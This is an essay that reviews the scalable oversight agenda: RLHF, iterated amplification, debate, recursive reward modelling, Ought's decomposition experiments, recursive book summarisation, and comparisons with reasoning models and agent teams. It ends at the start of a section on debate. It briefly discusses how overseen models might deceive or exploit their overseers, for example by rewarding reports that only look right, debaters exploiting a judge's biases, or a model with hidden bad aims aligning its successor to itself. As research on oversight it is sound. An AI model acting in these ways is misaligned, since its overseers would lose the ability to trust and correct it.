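# What the scalable oversight agenda has achieved: assessments after ten years

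## What did the scalable oversight agenda promise?

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory in London) laid out its main ideas between 2016 and 2018. The three best-known proposals are iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. All three use AI systems to help a person check an AI system's work, but in different ways.

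A model might write a hundred-page report on whether quantitative easing (a central bank's buying of bonds to push interest rates down) worked. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the same example. A rater with an hour to spend can tell whether the prose is clear and the charts look professional, but can't rerun the statistics, look up two hundred citations or notice that the report omits a study that contradicts its conclusion. If the rater's score is the training signal, training rewards reports that look right to someone with an hour to check them. Such reports are often right, but when looking right and being right differ, training favours looking right. The same problem arises with a long program, which may work on the few inputs the rater tries and still have a security hole on line 14,000.

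### Training on human judgment

This worry arises from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn a high numerical score, called a reward. Most work, unlike a game, has no built-in score, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got one from people. RLHF became a standard step in training chatbots some years later.

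A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and its predictions then served as the reward. If R(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that the person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the recorded picks as closely as possible.

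The method was attractive because it needed little human feedback. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and the reward model supplied the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. But the method depends on raters' judgments, and a backflip is easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds for the average comparison, which is long enough to see whether a figure has landed on its feet but not to judge the report on quantitative easing. If raters choose hurriedly, the reward model learns to predict those hurried choices.

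The phrase "scalable oversight" appeared a year before that paper and first referred to a milder problem. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for cases where a designer can evaluate the true objective, but doing so often is impractical. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask all day. Ideally, it would be judged by how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking closely at the office, but in training it is only practical to glance around for visible dirt. Their main suggestion was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which easily observed signs predict the reward on the others.

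RLHF already provided a good part of an answer to that problem. The current sense of "scalable oversight" refers to a harder one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as overseeing models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, while the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that with very capable systems the issue shifts from human effort to safety, because people may be unable to tell whether a system is serving or deceiving them. Slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate* state, "Human feedback is not scalable". A rater could judge the cleaning robot correctly after a few more hours of looking, but might never be able to judge the report correctly.

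### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to build the missing training signal out of smaller judgments that people can make. For the report on quantitative easing, the procedure would run like this:

1. An expert overseer, H, faces the question "How good is this report?" and breaks off smaller ones. Do the figures in chapter three match their sources? Is the comparison period fair?
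2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the smaller questions.
3. H reads the answers and settles on a grade. H and the copies together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, X).
4. The developers train X to give that grade directly, without the smaller questions. This is distillation: training one model to reproduce quickly what a slower process or system produces.
5. The improved X goes back to the first step as a better assistant.

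Written as a formula, with k counting the rounds, the loop "amplify, then distil" is

Xₖ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Xₖ))

At the start X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only the simplest answers. Those answers make H slightly more capable in the next round, X learns the slightly better answers that result, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues hoped to end with a model that approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". If everyone in the team hands down five questions, ten layers of delegation put nearly ten million copies at the bottom. H never needs to read the whole report, since H can look at small parts of a long document as the questions require. To save H time, another model learns to imitate how H chooses questions and combines answers.

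Amplification most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero uses a slow search through possible moves to improve on a network's first guess, then trains the network to predict what the search would have found. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano hoped that if powerful AI turned out to look like this, it "might get us much of the way to an aligned AI", meaning one that does what people intend. But while the rules of Go determine who won, amplification has no outside score, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H divides the question and weighs the replies.

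So a great deal depends on H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, stated two assumptions: that a person can break a given piece of a task into clear smaller components, and that a person can do the smallest pieces, such as saying whether one line in a log file is suspicious. But the collaboration can be very inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do 10% better than one.

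In another respect it is high, because the proposal needs something close to factored cognition, the hypothesis that many short, separate pieces of work can together accomplish hard thinking even though none of them covers the whole problem. An economist who has read all of the report and twenty others like it might distrust it because its account is incoherent, and it is not obvious which small questions would lead to the same suspicion. Christiano and colleagues drew an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of a model would not have. The analogy is fair, but members of an organisation spend years learning the context of their work. The researchers' experiments could not settle whether the hypothesis holds, because they used five algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program took the human's place.

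For the models, the agenda relies on distillation copying the amplified system's good judgment without adding new aims or errors. Training must also cover the smaller questions, not only the ones people care about, or the assistants will have to guess at the answers.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification better, and published first, in May 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge. Each answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the developers train both sides by self-play, as with Go. After training, they can get an answer without holding the debate.

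For the report, each debater would submit its own hundred-page version, most of which the judge would never read. Suppose one debater writes that bond purchases lowered long-term interest rates by a full percentage point. The other replies that this estimate rests on a single study, and that the figure in that study is half as large. The first must defend the number, and the two argue over narrower and narrower claims until they reach one the judge can check, perhaps a line in a table. Because the opponent could have attacked any sentence and chose this one, a failed attack is some evidence for the sentences it didn't attack.

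This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called the claim empirical, but gave a mathematical reason to take it seriously. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one system presents a single argument x and nobody opposes it, the judge can settle questions of the form

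∃x H(q, x)

that is, "there is an x that passes the check". These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. Add an opponent who may answer with any y, and the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

or "there is an x that survives every reply". With a number of turns that may itself grow polynomially, the alternation reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. The same modest judge, then, can settle many more questions by listening to two perfect opponents than by listening to one advocate.

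For example, suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰. The judge can check whether one number is prime but cannot check about 10³⁰ of them. The first debater, Alice, states a total and a count for each half of the range, which must add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is also false, and her opponent, Bob, picks a false one. Alice then gives counts for the two halves of that range, and they repeat this until, after a hundred rounds, only one number remains. The judge tests that number and exposes the false claim. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no way to win.

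The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and a judge who makes no slips. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. (A later result, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets the honest side win with limited computing time.)

"AI Safety via Debate" reported one small machine experiment. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time; after a debate, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The figures with and without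 debate are not fully comparable, because in the debate the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. The liar also had to commit to a false digit in advance, and without that rule the six-pixel result fell to 74.4%. Pixels cannot mislead in the way sentences can, so the experiment gave almost no evidence about whether people could judge debates reliably.

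The agenda assumes that people judge well enough. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate corrects a judge's errors and biases. Below that threshold, debate would make them worse, because the winning strategy would be to exploit the judge. Nobody knew whether people were above the threshold. AI systems of 2019 could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so the paper proposed testing this with human debaters.

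Irving and colleagues had listed many of the difficulties themselves. A judge may keep a prior belief whatever the opposing debater says. Some questions, such as those about quantitative easing, depend on weighing many pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarize the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence simply add up, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works in other cases. Debate also requires the two sides to be about equally strong and self-play to settle near the best strategies. Self-play might instead cycle, with both debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to catch lies, and then losing to a liar.

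### Recursive reward modelling

The third proposal stays closest to RLHF. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) started from a reward model trained on a user's feedback. For tasks where the user can no longer give good feedback, they proposed that each system help the user judge the next. The user trains the first system, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task simple enough to judge alone. The user then evaluates each later system, Aₖ, with help from Aₖ₋₁.

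In the report example, A₁ might learn to check whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it, and a patient person can verify its answers. A₂ might learn to review statistical analyses, with the user grading its reviews using A₁'s help. A₃ then writes the report, and the user grades it with A₂'s help. In a talk, Leike (2019) illustrated the idea with a checklist for judging whether a research paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The assistants assess each item, and the person makes the overall judgment.

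Leike and colleagues assumed that models can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Peer review is everyday evidence for the second assumption, since many people can assess a paper that they could not have written. Leike and colleagues noted that a bare yes or no to "Did quantitative easing work?" is an exception, because it is about as hard to check as to produce. In that case, the assumption holds only if the user also demands an explanation.

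Leike and colleagues raised the two main weaknesses themselves. The first is that the checklist has to be complete, because a system under training may do anything with an aspect that nobody scores. The second is that errors may accumulate. If A₁ misreads one citation in fifty, A₂ might inherit the mistake, correct it or learn to exploit it. If the errors were bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, with the trustworthiness of each system supporting that of the next. Without a bound the argument fails, and Leike and colleagues left open whether one exists.

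The three proposals are closely related. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that trains on rewards instead of imitation, and Irving and colleagues argued that debate and amplification are roughly equivalent in theory. The main practical difference is who finds the weak spot in the report. In amplification, H has to think of the right question. In debate, an opponent with every reason to find the weak spot looks for it, which is an advantage if no human would think of the right question. In recursive reward modelling, the user divides up the evaluation, perhaps with a model suggesting what the user has left out. All three depend on people being able to judge a large piece of work soundly through small checks.

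### The hopes, and how to score them

As claims that evidence could support or refute, the hopes come to this:

- On real tasks, people can divide the work among copies of a model and get better results than one copy gives. Christiano and colleagues left "a convincing demonstration" to future work but thought success likely.
- With human judges, the best strategy in a debate is honesty, and it yields information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", in the words of Irving and colleagues.
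- Evaluation with AI help stays easier than the task itself as tasks grow, and mistakes shrink or at least stay bounded from one system to the next.
- Safe training is competitive. Leike and colleagues wanted it to have no "drawbacks in cost and performance" compared with other ways of training, so that nobody has a reason to skip it.
- The methods go on working for systems with superhuman performance across many domains. Leike and colleagues regarded anything less as a stopgap.

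The founders hedged all of these promises and gave no dates or odds. OpenAI said amplification "could prove to be a scalable approach to AI safety" and called the idea very early. Leike and colleagues warned readers not to treat their paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They also didn't require certainty before trusting new systems. It would be enough to say with confidence that these were more aligned than current ones. The firmest commitments were about the research itself. OpenAI planned to replace the hand-written program with real people, and said it was already scaling up its methods to more realistic problems.

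Three tests can be used to judge whether the agenda fulfilled its hopes. The first is whether a method works in experiments. A person should reach the right answer more often with the method than without it, on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the person does not.

The second is whether developers use the method to train the models they deploy. The founders wanted methods cheap enough to compete, and a method that nobody uses in training has not met that aim, however good its theory. Adoption does not prove that a method makes models safer, since a company may adopt it because it makes a product more pleasant.

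The third is whether the method keeps working once models exceed their overseers. The agenda exists for this case, which is also the hardest to study. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out, without an independent source of truth, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for superior reasoning. But a judge who has not seen a document differs from one who could not follow it, so success with the substitute is evidence for a method but does not show how it would fare against a system that reasons better than its judge.

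## Why were amplification and decomposition set aside, and are they now in use under other names?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested amplification and the hypothesis it rests on, factored cognition, but each test left out part of the proposal. Christiano and colleagues ran the whole training loop but used a script as the overseer. Ought, a nonprofit laboratory that studied how to divide reasoning into parts, used people and no models. OpenAI used people and models together to summarise novels, but it split the books by a fixed rule and did not carry out the distillation. The results were mixed and did not settle whether people can divide hard thinking into small pieces, and most of the researchers moved on before anyone ran a test that could settle it.

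### Puzzles with a script as overseer

One of the five puzzles in the 2018 experiments concerns shuffles. A fixed shuffle sends each of 64 items to a new place, and the model X has to say where an item will be after as many as 63 shuffles. If σ(x) is the place to which one shuffle sends x, and σᵏ(x) is its place after k shuffles, the script split every question by two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

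For a question about 13 shuffles, the script queried X for the item's position after six, queried it again for where an item starting from that position would be after another six, and looked up the last shuffle itself. The script could answer questions about two or three shuffles by lookup alone, so X learned those answers first. The script could then use X to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63, without anyone giving X the correct answers to the longer questions.

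The other puzzles involved following chains of variable assignments, adding up the values of a function, and finding routes and roots in networks. X learned all five almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It used about twice the computation per question but needed much less input from the overseer. Christiano and colleagues called the script between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. They expected a similar reduction on realistic tasks, reasoning that splitting a question is easier than answering it without help.

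That is true of shuffles, where the two rules are known to be right and only need to be applied, but less obviously true of the report on quantitative easing, where most of the difficulty may lie in choosing the right smaller questions. The experiments could not show whether people can divide real tasks, but they did show that the loop can be stable without an outside score, even though X's training target changed whenever X improved.

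### People in place of models

Ought's experiments tested decomposition with people, without any machine learning. If small pieces of work can add up to hard thinking, then a group of people who each see only one piece should be able to solve a hard problem together.

In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber, with Ought's help, ran a programming relay. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code, and each would have taken one of the players 20 to 90 minutes alone. In the relay, each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had never seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that no one could find in ten minutes. On another problem the final answer was off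 by about one part in a hundred million.

One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The same player made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The organisers drew only a weak conclusion, because the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, and nobody had properly compared them with people working alone.

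Ought then moved from dividing up the work to dividing up the checking, which is closer to what an overseer needs. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each saw only one step of an argument could together tell a true claim from a false one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, attached quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge then gave a probability that their step held. If the judges' combined probability for any step was too low, the argument failed.

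Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the procedure accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. The same procedure was 65% accurate with one-level arguments, which had quotations but no smaller claims, and 55% accurate with bare claims.

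These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The best rule for two-level arguments nearly let the most sceptical judge decide each step. Under two other reasonable-looking rules, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, including false claims the experts had made up.

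This kind of disagreement matters more in longer arguments. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will accept every step of a sound four-step argument about 66% of the time, and of a 30-step one about 4%. Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and to work up to five-level arguments about whole collections of books. It could not show from its data that two levels were better than one.

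One error was to accept a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no passage short enough to quote did. Some true claims failed because no short quotation could prove them. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought proposed two changes but had tested neither. Letting the second expert explain a rebuttal, instead of only quoting, was meant to catch more false claims. Building larger arguments was meant to support true claims whose evidence is indirect.

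### Novels, six hundred tokens at a time

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to summarise entire novels. Paul Christiano, who had proposed amplification, and Jan Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modelling, managed the team.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. Two more such rounds produced a single summary of the book. At every level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written ones, and a reward model learned from their choices. They judged a summary only against the text the model had been given,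 which might itself be a string of summaries, so nobody needed to have read the book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues took 40 popular books from 2020, which the model could not have seen, and paid two people to read each one. On a seven-point scale, these readers gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to more than 15%. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same marks but were much better on average. The model's summaries tended to read like lists of events.

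This was the closest anyone had come to amplification on a real task. People supervised summaries of texts they had not read, and the model learned to write recognisable ones. But mistakes in the lower summaries passed into every summary above them, which caused problems at the top of the tree. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on its first branch alone, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, a result Wu and colleagues called disappointing and could not fully explain.

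They also doubted whether splitting was the right approach to a novel at all. A novel's meaning can be spread so widely that no single piece contains it. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand, the model reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes plain that it was an invitation to dance. A clue in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last chapter. Love or resentment may build up through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had failed on the same kind of material two years earlier, on a different task and without models, so it is unlikely that either result came only from how the experiment was designed.

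The project tested only part of amplification. The program cut up books by a fixed rule, so nobody learned whether people or models could work out how to split a task. Wu and colleagues also left out distillation, in which a single model would have learned to go straight from book to summary. One reason for cutting up books was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, far too few for a novel. That reason disappeared within a few years, when models became able to read a whole book. The other reason, that the person giving feedback hadn't read the book, remained.

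### Why they stopped

By 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI and gone back to theory, and some readers took this as a judgment against amplification. He denied it that year in an exchange about his research methods. He wrote that he had put theory aside for a time "because I wanted to help get applied work going" and was now returning to it for various reasons. He said the explanation was "definitely not" that he had come to think the algorithms weren't ready for applied work.

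He did have doubts about amplification, but they were older than the move. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he believed that "we needed more fundamental extra ingredients". That was months before the paper with the shuffling puzzles came out, and before Ought had published any results, so the experiments can't have changed his mind.

Christiano had been troubled by knowledge that overseers cannot reach by splitting a question into smaller ones. Suppose a model has read vast amounts of text in two languages, while its overseers speak only one of them. The model may translate well because it has absorbed patterns from all that text. But if the overseers break "What does this sentence mean?" into smaller questions, they can't answer those either. In principle, copies of the model could redo the learning inside the tree of questions,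 each studying a share of the text and passing a summary of the patterns upwards. Christiano objected that those summaries would be too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to produce afresh for each question. The economist in the previous section who distrusts a report because of twenty others like it is in a similar position, except that the overseer can question the economist.

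Christiano also came to think that there was a limit to how far the tree of questions could usefully grow, since its size seemed to depend on how capable the models were. His next proposal, imitative generalisation, was meant to avoid the first difficulty. It replaces splitting the question with a search for notes that would let people predict the data well themselves, in this case something like a grammar and a dictionary. He regarded this as continuous with amplification, and in another reply from that period he still called amplification "a plausible algorithm" for training systems with superhuman abilities.

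Much depends on the standard Christiano was applying. He looks for the worst case, and counts a story about how a method might fail as plausible until someone shows it isn't. He said he already had such a story about an early version of amplification by the time he finished writing it up. Geoffrey Irving, he said, had the more usual aim of finding something that works well enough in practice. By Irving's standard, the translation problem limits what amplification can do, but isn't obviously a reason to drop it.

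Ought's reasons were more practical. From about 2021 it focused on Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people find and compare scientific papers. About 1,500 people were using it each month by early 2022. Ought's staff explained that users gave them quick feedback and a supply of real tasks, whereas in the earlier experiments choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. They added, "As a team we just like building things". They still saw this as work on decomposition. A co-founder described Elicit as "our bet on the compositional approach", because it divides a literature review into steps that a person can inspect, which is a form of process supervision.

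The programme of controlled experiments on people ended. Asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition apart from the work on Elicit, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller named a few interested researchers elsewhere, starting with Sam Bowman at New York University (*All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*).

### The argument over bureaucracies

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought there had never been much to find out. In a 2022 essay, which he called a rant and warned was harsher than his considered view, he attacked the idea of solving problems by dividing them among people who each see only a fragment. His main target was HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised end point of amplification that he called "The Infinite Bureaucracy". In HCH, a person with a short time to answer a question can pass parts of it to other people in the same position,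 who can do the same, without limit.

Defenders of HCH say that real bureaucracies fail because of office politics, which copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that their organisations fail anyway. He argued that someone has to know enough about the whole problem to say which pieces matter and how they fit, and that such people are scarce. For example, he expected a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law. He pointed out that people have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to close that gap.

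He accepted that some work divides well, as on assembly lines, and he was more hopeful about mathematics. But a plan to align AI by decomposition needs nearly all the problems along the way to be divisible, and he thought a single indivisible one could make the plan fail.

The programming relay was his main experimental evidence. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that one person usually ended up ignoring them and solving the problem alone. The organisers agree that the notes were messy, but they also describe three attempts at one problem in which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. They leave open whether practice would have helped.

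The replies mostly addressed the comparison with human organisations. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to alignment discussions who was sceptical of HCH, pointed out that economists trace most of the waste in organisations to people having different interests, so their theories predict that most of it would disappear if everyone had the same interests. Wentworth answered that people in groups also lack information about what things cost each other. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates trusted each other but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped after they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a person brought home.

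Wentworth's second worry applies even if no one is selfish. A worker somewhere in an enormous tree might ignore the assigned question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it on. Over enough branches, the messages that reach the top are the ones people feel most compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true.

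Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more optimistic about teams of models than about bureaucracies. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but the developer of a widely used model has to work out a good procedure only once. Wentworth accepted that point. Before anyone played the relay, Shah had predicted that a hard problem would take the players more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He attributed this to the ten-minute limit, and would have been much more hopeful with 30 minutes. Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, saw little to gain from an "endless and uninteresting game" of trading real-world examples, and asked how the field could learn better from its results.

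Wentworth's examples support a narrower conclusion than he drew. They are good evidence against dividing work into very small pieces, but much weaker evidence about teams whose members each understand most of the job. Another sceptic in the discussion, who had experience of designing complicated devices, observed that a team of ten can beat any one of its members if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge largely overlaps. With 100 people who each have a tenth of the time, the sceptic said, the project collapses. This fits the relay, the film reviews and the novels, which all went wrong where a worker lacked context. Christiano and colleagues also needed less than Wentworth supposed for training to start, because a team only has to do slightly better than one copy of the model, though improvement would still stop at a problem that no team could split.

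### Reasoning models

By 2025, AI developers were doing several things that resemble amplification. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and do better when allowed more steps. In teams of agents, one copy of a model divides up a job and other copies carry out the parts. Developers also routinely train models on the output of slower or larger ones. One company, Deep Cogito, uses the old name, saying that its Cogito models come from "iterated distillation and amplification". The name alone is little evidence that the method is the same. *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)* (Clay, 2025), a blog post by someone impressed with the first of these models, calls the company's explanation of the method somewhat brief.

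There is a serious case that training a language model on its own reasoning resembles amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) allows that the overseer in the simplest version of amplification need not always be an actual person. A language model that reasons at length about a question gives a better answer than its first guess, and it can then be trained to give that better answer immediately. If the model is treated as a rough simulation of a person, this process is amplification followed by distillation, with extra thinking time in place of extra copies. Some developers do train models on the conclusions of their own reasoning.

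The best-known reasoning models were trained with a different loop. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed it, but DeepSeek published how it was made. According to the newsletter Ahead of AI, DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without worked examples. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The table compares this loop with the one from 2018.

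| Step | Amplification | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Any question, including those with no known answer | A mathematics or programming problem with an automatic check |
| Split it | The overseer, or a model trained to copy the overseer's choices, asks smaller questions | The model splits the problem as it writes, in whatever way it likes |
| Answer it | Copies of the model answer the parts and the overseer combines them | The model works through to a final answer, many times over |
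| Judge the answer | Nobody does: the combined answer is taken as the target | A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs tests |
| Train | The model learns to give the combined answer directly | The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in its successful attempts |
| Repeat | The improved model helps with harder questions | The improved model makes new attempts |

The two differ in the row on judging. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues wrote that the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration, the family of techniques that includes AlphaGo Zero, was that theirs had no external objective. R1-Zero has one, a verifiable reward, so by their criterion it belongs with AlphaGo Zero. Christiano had hoped in 2017 that powerful AI would look rather like AlphaGo Zero. Reasoning models did come to resemble it, but they also kept its reliance on an external objective.

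Training on final answers helps with the problem that had bothered Christiano. If a model has learned a pattern that no person could explain or check in small steps, amplification has no good way to elicit it. Training on final answers can, because nobody has to follow how the model got there. This is a large part of why it produces capable models, and also why it offers none of the assurance that amplification was supposed to give. An attempt that reaches the right number through a bad argument earns the same reward as one with a good argument. The report on quantitative easing has no answer key, so the loop in the right-hand column can't start until somebody supplies a judge, which is the problem the agenda set out to solve.

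Amplification discards the tree of questions after training, and the finished model answers directly, perhaps by a route quite unlike the overseer's, whereas a reasoning model writes out its steps every time someone uses it. In the terms of 2018, it is permanently being amplified. Distillation also has a different purpose. According to Ahead of AI, DeepSeek passed the abilities of the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion by fine-tuning them on its outputs. In amplification, the student is the same model whose copies made up the team, and the purpose is to enable it to do more than it could before.

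### Teams of agents

Teams of agents more closely resemble the systems described in the early amplification papers. A lead agent receives a question, such as whether quantitative easing worked, and writes instructions for several other agents. One searches for studies, another reruns the statistics and a third checks citations. Each has its own working memory and returns a short report, and the lead agent combines the reports into an answer. This is almost exactly the amplified system, except that a model replaces the human overseer.

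Christiano and colleagues already expected to let a model choose the smaller questions once X was good enough, and their experiments used a second model that imitated the overseer's choices. A lead agent that developers train on whether the job succeeded instead learns to split work in whatever way raises the success rate. Its reward is the same whether or not a human reader could understand its instructions to the other agents. If developers only prompt a finished model to lead a team, and never train a model on what the team produces, they are using amplification without distillation.

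Agent teams also partly answer Wentworth's objection, but they don't support factored cognition. A player in the relay could read perhaps a few thousand words in ten minutes, while a current agent can read the hundred-page report, the data and the other agents' notes before it starts. Developers give agents shared files and let them exchange messages because the work goes better when each has information about the others' work. This makes the teams more like the ten engineers with overlapping knowledge and less like workers who each see one fragment. The original hypothesis was that the pieces could be small enough for a person to check one at a time, so a team that succeeds because every member has read everything is no evidence for it.

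### What was supposed to keep each model aligned

The safety argument for amplification was inductive. Christiano wrote in 2018 of "starting the induction from an aligned human". If the overseer and the assistants all have good aims, together they should be fit to train a slightly more capable assistant, and so on. The 2020 overview of proposals adds a safeguard for distillation, the weak step in the process. Each time the training target changes, the amplified system also inspects the new model, in case it has learned something other than what it was taught.

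The loop that trained R1-Zero contains nothing like this. Its reward covers answers and format, so developers who want a model to have good aims have to train for them in other stages. But the inductive argument has reappeared without the splitting of questions. In an online discussion in late 2025, one participant argued that an aligned model can help to align the next, slightly more capable model, and so on. It is "like induction", he wrote, and "we know the base case works because we have Opus 3", a Claude model that Anthropic released in 2024. He thought the evidence so far favoured iterated distillation and amplification. His chain starts from a model that people have judged to be well behaved, whereas Christiano's started from a person.

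An alignment researcher at Anthropic agreed that this was "the main hope/plan" and gave it a reasonable chance of working, but he had two worries. He expected the gap between successive models to widen as progress sped up, making each step harder to supervise than the last. He also worried that a model with undetected bad aims could align its successor to itself. Another participant questioned the first worry because recent gaps look roughly constant on an index built from many benchmarks. Nobody in the exchange claimed that the process already worked without human help. The Anthropic researcher said that the company still relied extensively on people looking for problems directly. On leaving the work to the previous model, he said "we are very much not there yet".

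## Why did work on debate slow after 2020?

Debate is easier to test with people than amplification is. Amplification with a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who haven't seen each other's work, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. In 2019 a small team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving began holding such debates. By the end of 2020 they had found a dishonest tactic that no rule change seemed to stop, and Barnes and Christiano moved on to other work. Researchers at New York University tried a simpler kind of debate in 2022 and found that it didn't help their judges. Work on debate never stopped altogether, but it slowed, partly because language models could not yet debate well.

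### Physics problems and dishonest experts

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compared supervising a very capable AI system to paying a physicist. If a layperson pays for answers that look good, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and wrong ones. If some rules made honesty the physicist's best policy, similar rules might work for a model.

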